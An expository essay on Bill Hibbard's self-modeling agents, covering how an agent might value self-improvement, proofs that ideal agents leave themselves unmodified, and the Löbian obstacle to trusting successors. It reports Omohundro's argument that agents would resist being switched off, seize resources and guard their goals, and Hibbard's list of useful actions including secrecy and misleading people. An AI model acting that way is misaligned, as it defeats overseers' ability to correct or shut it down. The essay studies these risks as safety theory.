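# Bill Hibbard's self-modeling agents and safe self-improvement

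## Why standard models of an AI agent cannot weigh their own improvement

A self-modeling agent is a theoretical design for an AI system that learns the value of its actions from its own record, including actions that change the system itself. Bill Hibbard proposed it in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, a four-page paper for the AGI-14 conference in Quebec City in August 2014. Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center and the principal author of Vis5D, a program for displaying scientific data in 3D. The paper also lists an affiliation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI.

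The paper argues that definitions of AI agents and their environments should avoid infinite sets, because our universe can hold only a finite amount of information. It also argues that an agent that gains resources over time can evaluate its actions without assuming anything about the form it will later take, and that agents in a finite universe can reason with a logic that is both consistent and complete. Hibbard was building on *Model-based Utility Functions*, which he posted in 2011 and published in a journal in 2012, and on *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 conference paper that won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he wrote that the prize paper had been "largely forgotten". He developed the self-modeling agent further in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014, revised 2015),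 where its utility comes from human values.

A machine with limited computing power would often do better with more, but it has to decide whether to pursue the extra power before it has it. The standard mathematical model of an agent gives it no way to make that decision because of how the model computes the value of an action.

### The agent and its look-ahead

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation in return, and the sequence of all actions and observations so far is its history, h. A utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1 that says how good it is. The agent also has an environment model, a program inferred from the history, which supplies ρ(o | ha), the probability of observation o if the agent takes action a after history h. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies utility once for each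 step it lies in the future. From these parts Hibbard defines the value of a history and the value of an action:

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The value of a history is its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories that might result, with each possible observation weighted by its probability. The two equations apply recursively until a final time step T, after which all values are zero. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is to take the action with the highest value, v(ha). Hibbard compares the procedure to a giant game of chess in which the agent and the environment alternate moves.

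In an example of this calculation from the book, a police robot sees a hitman aiming at a victim and can either shoot or hold fire. If it holds fire, the victim dies with probability 0.7 (an outcome worth 0.2), is wounded with probability 0.2 (worth 0.6) or escapes with probability 0.1 (worth 1.0). The expected value is 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.36. If it shoots, the victim escapes and the hitman either dies with probability 0.7 (worth 0.8) or is only wounded with probability 0.18 (worth 0.9). Those outcomes contribute 0.722, and less likely ones bring the expected value to 0.764, so the robot shoots.

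A full look-ahead repeats this at every later step, for every action and every possible observation, so the amount of computation grows quickly. With ten actions and ten observations possible at each step, looking ten steps ahead means evaluating 10²⁰ futures.

The ideal version of this agent, AIXI, ignores the computing resources it would need. Marcus Hutter set it out in a 2005 book. AIXI models its environment using every program for a universal Turing machine (an abstract computer with unlimited memory) that would have produced the observations so far. A program q of length |q| bits gets weight 2^(−|q|), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. Hutter proved that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in some other. Agents that start with some knowledge of our world can still do better in it than AIXI, which is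 why Hibbard remarks that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car under AIXI's control.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding all the programs that fit the history would require knowing which candidates eventually halt, and Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. AIXI is also separate from its environment. It sends actions and receives observations, but nothing in the environment can alter the machine doing the calculation, which is why *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes such an agent as immortal.

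### Actions that serve almost any aim

Real machines are not immortal, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that this would shape their behavior whatever their goals. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have a set of "drives". In his *AGI-08 Talk* on the paper, he used the example of a robot whose only aim is to play chess. Such a robot will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It will try to acquire matter and energy so that it can play more or better chess, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts. It will try to improve itself, because faster algorithms would raise its performance for the rest of its existence. And it will guard its utility function, because a future version with a different aim would stop pursuing chess.

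Part of this follows from the look-ahead equations. Suppose an agent has two steps left and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If it works at both steps, it gets utility 0.5 each time, for a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it spends the first step acquiring a second machine, it gets 0.2 now and 0.9 at the next step, for a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01. It therefore acquires the machine, although its utility function has no term for machines. With γ = 0.5, the agent works at both steps instead, because that is worth 0.75 and acquiring the machine is worth 0.65. This suggests that the weight the agent gives to later utility matters as much as the size of the gain.

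Hibbard accepted the danger but objected to the word "drives" and to Nick Bostrom's "instrumental goals". He used the term "unintended instrumental actions" for actions, such as taking resources or protecting itself, that an agent chooses because they help with almost any aim. The model contains a utility function, an environment model and a choice of actions, but no other motive that could compete with the utility function. An agent will take resources from people only if doing so raises its utility. Hibbard argued that if utility rises with human health and well-being, it will not motivate any action that makes people worse off.

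Hibbard and Omohundro disagree less in substance than their dispute over terms implies. Omohundro had defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and a well-chosen utility function is one way to counteract them. Hibbard's term implies that preventing such behavior depends entirely on the utility function, which he did not think would be easy. The actions he lists as useful to an AI system include keeping secrets, misleading people and limiting other agents' choices. He had seen a harmless case of the last one in a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program improved greatly once he had it count its own available moves minus its opponent's. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

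### Why the ideal agent leaves itself alone

Self-improvement is the odd item on Omohundro's list because Hibbard had proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, that the ideal agent would not choose to rewrite itself, even if it could. This is Proposition 4 in the paper and Proposition 8.1 in the book.

For the proof he lets a policy return two things after each history: an action, and the policy to use from then on. An agent that keeps returning itself never changes. The value of policy π at history h becomes

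v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩

with the same averaging over observations as before. The optimal agent, π*, returns whichever pair of action and next policy has the highest value, and π* itself has to be among the policies on offer. In the book's version, Hibbard makes three assumptions:

- The environment has no access to the agent except through observations and actions.
- The agent has enough resources to carry out the calculation.
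- It changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so a tie leaves it as it is.

Suppose that after some history h the agent switched, choosing action a′ and a different policy π′. Since it switches only for a strict gain, v(π′, ha′) > v(π*, ha′). Each side is an average over the same observations with the same probabilities, so the inequality must hold for at least one observation o. If h′ is the history that results from o, then v(π′, h′) > v(π*, h′). Both sides contain the same present utility u(h′) and the same factor γ, so the pair that π′ would choose at h′ must have a higher value than the pair that π* would choose there. This contradicts the definition of π*, which chooses the highest-valued pair at every history, so the agent never switches.

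Omohundro reached much the same conclusion about utility functions without the mathematics, but he allowed exceptions that Hibbard's assumptions exclude. A system might add a preference for retaliation to its utility function and show it to rivals as a deterrent. This works only if the rivals can inspect the agent, which Hibbard rules out. A system might also delete part of a utility function that took up too much memory, but an agent with ample resources has no need to. Omohundro's remaining exception, a utility function that refers to the agent's own stored utility function, cannot occur in a model where utility depends only on actions and observations.

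The weak point of Hibbard's result is its tie-breaking rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) observes that Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. This holds even for an "ignorant" agent, which evaluates the future as if its present policy would stay in charge even after it modified itself. Such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself and might damage its own circuitry by accident. The paper proves a stronger result for agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their current utility function. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, however it breaks ties, at least along the course of events its own choices produce. This theorem is more useful for safety because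 it rules out this kind of failure, while Hibbard's shows only that the failure is avoidable.

Neither theorem assigns a value to improvement. An agent that already makes the best possible choice after every history cannot gain from a replacement, and if it completes any calculation within a single time step, a faster processor is worth nothing to it. Hibbard's 2012 statement of the proposition did not list sufficient resources among its assumptions, but the book does. The addition matters because the ideal agent differs from any real machine in having those resources.

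A real machine can only approximate the equations. According to Hibbard, the resources needed to find the best environment model grow exponentially with the length of the history, and looking ahead requires still more. Better approximations would lead to better choices, so the agent has good reason to seek more computing power. But it cannot calculate how much the extra power is worth, because to know what it would decide with greater resources, it would have to run the larger calculation. It lacks the resources to do that, and its environment keeps changing while it tries.

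The look-ahead in the equations also applies today's environment model, actions and observations to every future step, so it cannot represent a later version of the agent that predicts more accurately or has new sensors and limbs. The probabilities ρ(o | ha) do change as the history grows, so the equations can assign value to an action that brings in informative observations, but they leave out accuracy gained from more computation on the same data. They also leave out damage, since they assume that the agent will be there at every later step, choosing the best action. The standard model therefore cannot properly evaluate self-improvement and self-protection, two of the behaviors that worried Omohundro most.

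### Agents inside their environment

An obvious remedy is to make the agent part of the world it acts on, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring did in 2012 in two stages. In the first, the environment holds the agent's code and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy the agent will actually have, which may be different. Even in this first stage, no reinforcement-learning agent (one whose utility is a reward that arrives with its observations) can do as well as all other agents in every environment, because for any such agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

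Orseau and Ring then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. Actions and observations drop out, and what remains is a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each produced by the environment from those before it. In Hibbard's notation the value of such a sequence is

v(π₁:ₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁:ₜ) [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁:ₜ₊₁) + v(π₁:ₜ₊₁)]

where the sum runs over every agent that the environment might produce next. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. One of their illustrations is a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The pattern has a "heart", and utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Stray patterns drifting in from outside can destroy it, so the best initial program is the one that keeps the heart intact longest, perhaps by learning to dodge.

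This equation covers upgrades, injuries and death, which is an improvement over AIXI. But ρ now has to give the probability that the world will turn one agent into another, and Orseau and Ring offer no procedure for finding it. They acknowledge that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard attributed this gap to the framework's generality. An ordinary agent can infer its environment model from a record of actions and observations, but Orseau and Ring assume no such record. Their equation is also more useful to a designer than to a running machine, because it ranks initial programs but does not specify how a program should weigh an upgrade available to it.

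To fill this gap, Hibbard gave up the look-ahead and had the agent learn the value of improvement from the record of what followed its past actions. Earlier, in a 2013 MIRI report, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that builds a successor only after proving that the successor's actions will serve its goal.

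## How the self-modeling agent learns what an upgrade is worth

Hibbard's standard agent makes predictions by searching for the program that best accounts for its record of observations. The self-modeling agent runs the same search on a record that also contains a score for each of its past actions.

### Finding a program that fits the history

AIXI considers programs with unlimited memory. Hibbard allowed only programs with a fixed amount of memory, on the grounds that a finite universe needs nothing larger. These programs can make random choices, and their loops run a preset number of times, so every one of them finishes. After history h, the agent's environment model is the program q with the highest value of

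P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h. The first factor measures fit, and the second is the same preference for short programs that AIXI has.

Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. One program in Hibbard's book outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, so its fit is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Another has two internal states and responds to the agent's actions, and its fit is 0.224. That is 1.75 times as good, but each extra bit of length halves the second factor, so the agent will still prefer the simple program if it is at least one bit shorter. More observations could reverse this, because the two-state program's advantage multiplies if it keeps fitting better.

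The search always ends because the agent only has to check programs up to a certain length. One candidate program replays the observations made so far. It fits them perfectly, so if it is n bits long, it scores 2^(−n). Any longer program must score less, because its fit cannot exceed 1. But the number of candidates roughly doubles with each extra bit, and n grows with the history, so an exhaustive search is impractically slow. Hibbard suggested narrowing it with built-in functions for known physical, biological and economic processes. A call to such a function adds to a program's length but the function's definition does not, so programs that use established knowledge become shorter and therefore more probable.

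### Scoring past actions

Hibbard designed the agent to also predict the value of an action from experience, so that it would not have to simulate a bigger computer.

The agent begins by going back over its history. For each past action aᵢ, it adds up the utility that followed, from step i to the present step t, and rescales the sum:

ov(hᵢ₋₁aᵢ) = [u(hᵢ) + γu(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i) u(hₜ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

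This is the action's observed value. The division corrects for the record being short. When utility has been constant since the action, the result is exactly what the agent would get if that utility continued forever. The agent then rounds the result to one of a finite set of numbers.

Next, the agent attaches each observed value to the observation from the same step, which gives an expanded history h′. It searches for the program that best fits h′, just as it did for h. Because the scores are now part of the data, this program has to predict them as well, and the agent can ask it what score each possible next action would receive:

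v(hₜa) = Σᵣ ρ(ov(hₜa) = r | h′ₜa) r

Here r stands for a possible score. An action's value is the probability-weighted average of its possible scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. It does not look beyond that action, so it needs no assumptions about what it will be like later. In the book, the sets of possible actions and observations can also grow. The agent carries old entries over into the larger sets, so its record remains usable after it gains a new sensor or limb.

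The advantage over look-ahead is clearest when an action limits the agent itself. The online discussion *World-models containing self-models* describes an action that brings a fairly large reward but leaves the agent unable to do anything for the rest of the episode. A planner that models only how the environment responds to actions plans as if it could still choose freely at every later step, so it never learns what it loses by taking the action. An observed value would include that loss, because it adds up what actually followed.

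Hibbard also wanted a model-based utility function, computed from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. This makes it harder for the agent to raise its utility by tampering with its own sensors. But the definition is circular, because the observed values depend on utility, utility depends on the model, and the model depends on the observed values. Hibbard broke the circle by computing utility from the model of an earlier time step. In the book, he goes further by having the agent learn two separate models, one of the environment for computing utility and one of the action values.

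### What the scores look like after an upgrade

Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent gets utility 0.2 at every step with its present computer. Carrying on like this is worth 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4. An upgrade takes one step, during which the agent gets only 0.1, and afterwards it gets 0.6 at every step. The observed value of upgrading changes as the record grows:

| Steps in the record | Utility at the latest step | Observed value of upgrading |
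|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Many | 0.6 | 0.70 |

After one step the upgrade looks half as good as doing nothing, because the rescaling treats the lower reward during installation as if it would last forever. The agent recalculates its scores at every step, so in this example the mistake disappears almost at once. If installation took two steps, the upgrade would still score 0.2 after the second, although it would eventually be worth 0.45. Recent upgrades therefore tend to look worse than they are, and an agent that must decide again before they increase its reward will be using misleading scores.

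The scores also depend on what the agent does after the upgrade. If it used its new computer badly and got only 0.3 a step, the upgrade's observed value would settle at 0.4, no better than going without. If the upgrade's value were 0.7, the action just before it would score 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, even if that action had nothing to do with the upgrade. To separate these effects, the agent needs a record in which upgrades of different sizes follow different actions.

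Hibbard used chess as an example. In a 2013 article in the *ICGA Journal*, D. R. Ferreira showed an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Programmers can use this relation to estimate how well an improved program will play before building it. Hibbard expected his agent to learn a similar relation between its resources and its future utility. The chess example supports the claim that performance can be a fairly regular function of computing power, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could find such a function by itself, because Ferreira studied one kind of improvement in a game with fixed rules and a clear measure of success.

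Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, restated the idea in a January 2015 message that Hibbard (2015) answered the next month. If your average score has risen significantly every time you upgraded your hardware, a model far too small to simulate the real world, including you, might still predict that buying more hardware will raise your score. I think this is the best short statement of Hibbard's case. Fallenstein saw it as a way to handle some cases of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation not yet carried out.

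 The agent does not have to know what a larger computer would calculate, only how it has tended to fare after getting one.

In the reply, Hibbard said the framework could also protect an agent against others that can predict its actions. He had studied this problem with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. His programs used lookup tables to learn each other's habits, and a program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable. In the book, Hibbard therefore gives the agent an extra action, "choose at random", and the agent learns its value from the record, as it does for any other action. If a rival is predicting the agent's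 deliberate choices, those choices will score lower and the random action may score highest.

### Whether an agent can model itself

An obvious objection is that an agent cannot store an accurate, detailed model of a world that contains it, because the agent is smaller than that world, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency*. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a set of hypotheses that includes the truth and rules out the others. If the truth is too big to be in the set, many of the usual guarantees fail. The agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may not match how often the predicted events happen.

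Hibbard answered that an agent with limited history and resources will learn only approximate models of the world and of itself. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because a rough forecast of the agent's future scores does not have to contain a copy of the agent. But the forecast may still be inaccurate.

A participant in the *World-models containing self-models* discussion made the difficulty more precise. Suppose an agent tests every program of up to l bits and runs each for t steps. The whole search takes about 2^l × t steps, so each program has only t steps to predict a computation roughly 2^l times as long, or about a million times as long if l = 20. The same participant objected to predicting a quantity directly, without a model of the agent that affects it, because the agent then cannot discover that a detail of its code matters to the result until that part of the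 code runs. Hibbard's agent could therefore learn that faster processors have usually helped, but it could not inspect a new processor's design and notice a flaw that makes that processor an exception.

Theorists have made more progress with agents that have unlimited computing power. The simplest approach is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports mixed results for this variant. One obstacle is that AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. A reflective oracle removes this obstacle. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

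In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to define agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about. They proved that several of these agents can predict one another consistently. The agents' behavior also converges to a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. Such an agent may cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. The result shows that an agent can consistently include itself in its model of the world, but a reflective oracle does not help an agent that is short of computing power.

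### Upgrades the agent has never tried

The record contains scores only for actions the agent has taken. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) notes more generally that accurate predictions along the histories an agent has visited do not establish the value of actions it has not tried. The agent can extrapolate, as Ferreira's relation does for deeper searches, but a new kind of upgrade may have little in common with earlier ones.

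The agent can also become permanently cautious about upgrades. Suppose its only upgrade so far was faulty and the observed value of upgrading settled at 0.3, while continuing without an upgrade is worth 0.4. Hibbard's agent always takes the action with the highest predicted value, so it may never try another upgrade and get the evidence that would correct its estimate. The random action does not solve this, because the agent takes it only when its predicted value is highest. The book's remedy is a period of forced trials, in which the agent undergoes upgrades and damage whether or not it would choose them.

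However, the agent cannot learn about its own destruction by trial, because a destroyed agent records nothing afterwards and so never gives the fatal action a low score. The agent has to generalize from damage it has survived. This is a serious limitation because the design was supposed to evaluate self-protection as well as self-improvement, and destruction is the most important case to evaluate.

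### Proofs about later agents

Hibbard defined his agent but did not prove that it would learn to act well. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) gives such a proof for a related agent, Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI has a weighted set of hypotheses about its environment and another, its self-model, about its own policy. It values an action by the reward it expects if it takes that action and then behaves as its self-model predicts, rather than by searching for the best future plan.

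Self-AIXI improves because it picks an action at least as good as what its self-model would have done on average. The self-model then learns from that action as part of the history, which gives the next choice a better baseline. Catt and colleagues concluded that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as the history grows. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two. Unlike Hibbard's agent, which predicts values directly, Self-AIXI calculates them from an environment model.

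The proof depends on a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's shortfall from the best possible result must not be much larger after an unusual action than it is on the agent's normal path. They conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gave an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it is not certain that it will choose to swim once it is in the water. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming, it values the jump at 0.4, so it stays where it is and never discovers that it would have swum.

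Hibbard's agent could make the same mistake about an upgrade if its record gave it reason to doubt that it would use the new resources well. An agent that planned ahead would trust itself to swim, but would also ignore real threats to its self-control. In Wyeth's example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. In the robot's place, AIXI would keep going back into the contaminated room, each time planning to behave properly.

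Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem but later marked it as broken. The original proof also assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among the hypotheses in its self-model, without giving an example of a set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a set with reflective oracles, but leaves the off-policy condition unproved.

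The closest relative of Hibbard's agent is AIQI, which Kim and Lee (2026) describe in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI has no environment model. Like Hibbard's agent, it records in its history the discounted rewards that followed its past actions, learns to predict them and picks the action with the highest prediction. Hibbard's agent rescales unfinished scores, whereas AIQI waits until each score covers a fixed number of steps, so a recent investment cannot look bad merely because it is recent. Unlike Hibbard's agent, AIQI also takes a random action from time to time.

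Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually comes as close to optimal performance as its designer wants. With γ = 0.5 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their theorem holds if each score covers 8 steps, AIQI records a score every 14 steps, and it acts at random on at most one step in 200. The proof's main assumption is a "grain of truth", which means that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct one about its own future rewards, which depend on how AIQI itself behaves. Reflective oracles can meet this requirement too. Kim and Lee used the same method to repair the Self-AIXI result. If Self-AIXI also acts at random occasionally, the proof no longer needs the off-policy condition.

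These results show that an agent can learn to act well by predicting its own scores, which is the central idea of Hibbard's design. They do not apply to his agent as he defined it, because it does not explore regularly and uses unfinished scores. Kim and Lee also proved that AIQI can fail when another policy generated its history, since it then learns what actions were worth under that policy. Hibbard's forced trials could cause the same problem, because the agent learns partly from choices it did not make.

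Exploration can also be dangerous. If AIQI has ten possible actions and acts at random on one step in 200, it will try any given action by chance about once in 2,000 steps, even if that action destroys it. The theorem still holds, because it compares AIQI with the best that any agent could do from the same point, and no agent could do anything after a fatal action. AIQI is also a perfect Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power, so the proof does not show whether an agent with limited resources would learn the right value for an upgrade.

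## Does a finite universe remove the logical limits on trusting a successor?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent must prove that a successor will serve its goal before building it, whereas Hibbard's agent judges a successor by how earlier upgrades turned out. The best-known design that relies on proof is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. As Hibbard describes it, the machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the environment, following whatever policy its designers chose. The other searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it will bring more expected reward than continuing the search. When the search finds both, the machine switches. Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is globally optimal, meaning the machine could not have done better by searching longer. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find such a proof.

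The case for demanding proof is that small risks add up. If every rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophic error, an agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argued that proofs do not accumulate risk this way because they are as reliable as their axioms, which are either true for all the rewrites or not. He did not expect absolute safety or think that logic suited most of the physical world, but early self-modification would happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable.

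### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, a paper by Fallenstein and Soares for the same 2014 conference as Hibbard's, showed where this plan fails. Their agent has a default action for every observation and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof, in some theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent follows the suggestion if it verifies the proof, and otherwise takes the default action. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its default.

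Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design, which also uses T and whose defaults are no worse. To approve it, the agent would have to reason as follows:

1. The successor will either take its default action or follow a suggestion that T proves to be at least as good. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If the successor takes the default action, it does as well as the default.
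3. If it follows a suggestion, T proves that the suggestion is at least as good as the default, so the suggestion really is at least as good.

The third step assumes that whatever T proves is true, but T cannot prove that assumption. For the statement 0 = 1, the assumption is that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, this means T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, can prove its own consistency. By the more general Löb's theorem, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it proves φ itself. So if T proved this implication for every comparison the successor might make, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible policy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the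 Löbian obstacle.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simpler example. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same formal system the machine uses. When the assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine is waiting for, the machine cannot act on the report alone. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already establish that the proof will pass.

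Even if nobody doubted T, the obstacle would remain. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, points out that ordinary set theory proves Peano arithmetic consistent, and that a theory's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted the theory. The designers can have good reasons for confidence in T, but the agent cannot justify that confidence with a proof in T.

### The button that nobody presses

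Adding the missing assumption to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its situation unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either outcome satisfies its goal, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and the agent never presses the button.

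This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the agent from procrastinating in this case, and a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

One way around the obstacle is to use a sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

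Fallenstein and Soares thought a second approach more promising. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can show that the next is trustworthy on claims that something holds at every time t, where a computer can check each t separately. One such claim is that, for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. An agent that moves along this sequence can rewrite itself indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the method to discounted utility by comparing finite sums and allowing for the most that later steps could add.

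They also found that the Gödel machine has an extra problem. It carries on as a Gödel machine unless it can prove that a switch would be strictly better. But it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case it could later find a "proof" in favor of any action, which might be the best one. So it cannot prove that switching now is better than carrying on.

Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real AI systems to reason about the physical world by formal proof. They thought the problem would still arise without formal proof, because the argument for not pressing the button requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. The procrastination paradox also appeared, in almost the same form, in a system that Christiano and colleagues had designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities.

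### Hibbard's finite logic

Hibbard replied that agents do not need Peano arithmetic. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, or 10⁹⁰ excluding gravity. The limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so in the book Hibbard allows 10¹²⁴ bits, which is enough for the next trillion years. A universe of n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If the number of time steps is also limited, there are only finitely many possible histories, policies, utility functions and programs. Any statement about a successor is then about finitely many things.

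In such a world, "for all" is shorthand for a long list joined by "and", and "there exists" for a long list joined by "or". The book illustrates this with an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Sums and products wrap around, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 1. Take the statement that for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0. Written out in full, it becomes

(0+0=0 or 0+1=0 or 0+2=0) and (1+0=0 or 1+1=0 or 1+2=0) and (2+0=0 or 2+1=0 or 2+2=0)

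Each bracket contains one true equation, so the statement is true. The statement that some number multiplied by itself gives 2 becomes "0×0=2 or 1×1=2 or 2×2=2", which is false. Every statement in the theory comes out either true or false, never both, so the theory is decidable, complete and consistent.

Hibbard also argued that Gödel's second theorem does not apply to theories with a finite domain. Gödel assigned a number to every proof, so that "a theory T is consistent" becomes the claim that no number belongs to a proof of a contradiction in T. A theory with a finite domain has numbers for only finitely many proofs, so it cannot express its own consistency. Hibbard looked for a finite counterpart of Gödel's theorems and found none.

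This argument about unrestricted consistency is sound, but it does not give the agent a way to get from "my successor has proved this" to "this is true". In principle, the agent could avoid that step by working out what the successor would do in every possible situation. Hibbard conceded that a real agent may lack the resources for this, in which case it would have to search for ordinary proofs and would find only some of the truths. He regarded that as a practical problem, quite different from Gödel's.

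I think this concession gives up most of the practical benefit. Even with only two objects in the domain, a statement with 400 nested uses of "for all" and "there exists" expands into 2⁴⁰⁰ cases, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, which is more than the number of bits in Lloyd's universe. A program could check the cases one at a time without storing them, but it would still need time to check each one. Hibbard suggested using equations and procedures as shortcuts, which may work well for particular statements, but then the agent is relying on proofs again, including its successor's.

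Yudkowsky had argued that "in real life we're always bounded" was no excuse for failing to solve the simpler, unbounded problem. He compared this to chess, where researchers could describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power long before they could build a good one. Hibbard's procedure is a solution of that kind because, like perfect chess, it is a finite search that nobody can complete. However, an agent that could run the procedure would already know everything its successor was going to do, which leaves out the hard case of a successor that can work out things its builder cannot.

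### Limits on the length of proofs

Fallenstein and Soares had already assumed that the sets of actions and observations were finite. Their argument involves infinity because "provable" covers proofs of every length. Löb's theorem applies even if the agent wants to trust its successor about only a single action. A finite universe does limit how long a proof can be, because an agent has only so much time to write one.

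But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that limiting proof length does not automatically avoid Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as an agent's limit on proof length. Suppose a theory proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the theory also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. With an efficient encoding of proofs, f(k) needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is a very weak requirement.

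Critch's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program called FairBot, which can read each other's code. Each copy searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If k is large enough, both copies find a proof and cooperate, even though it seems that each would wait for the other until the search ran out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

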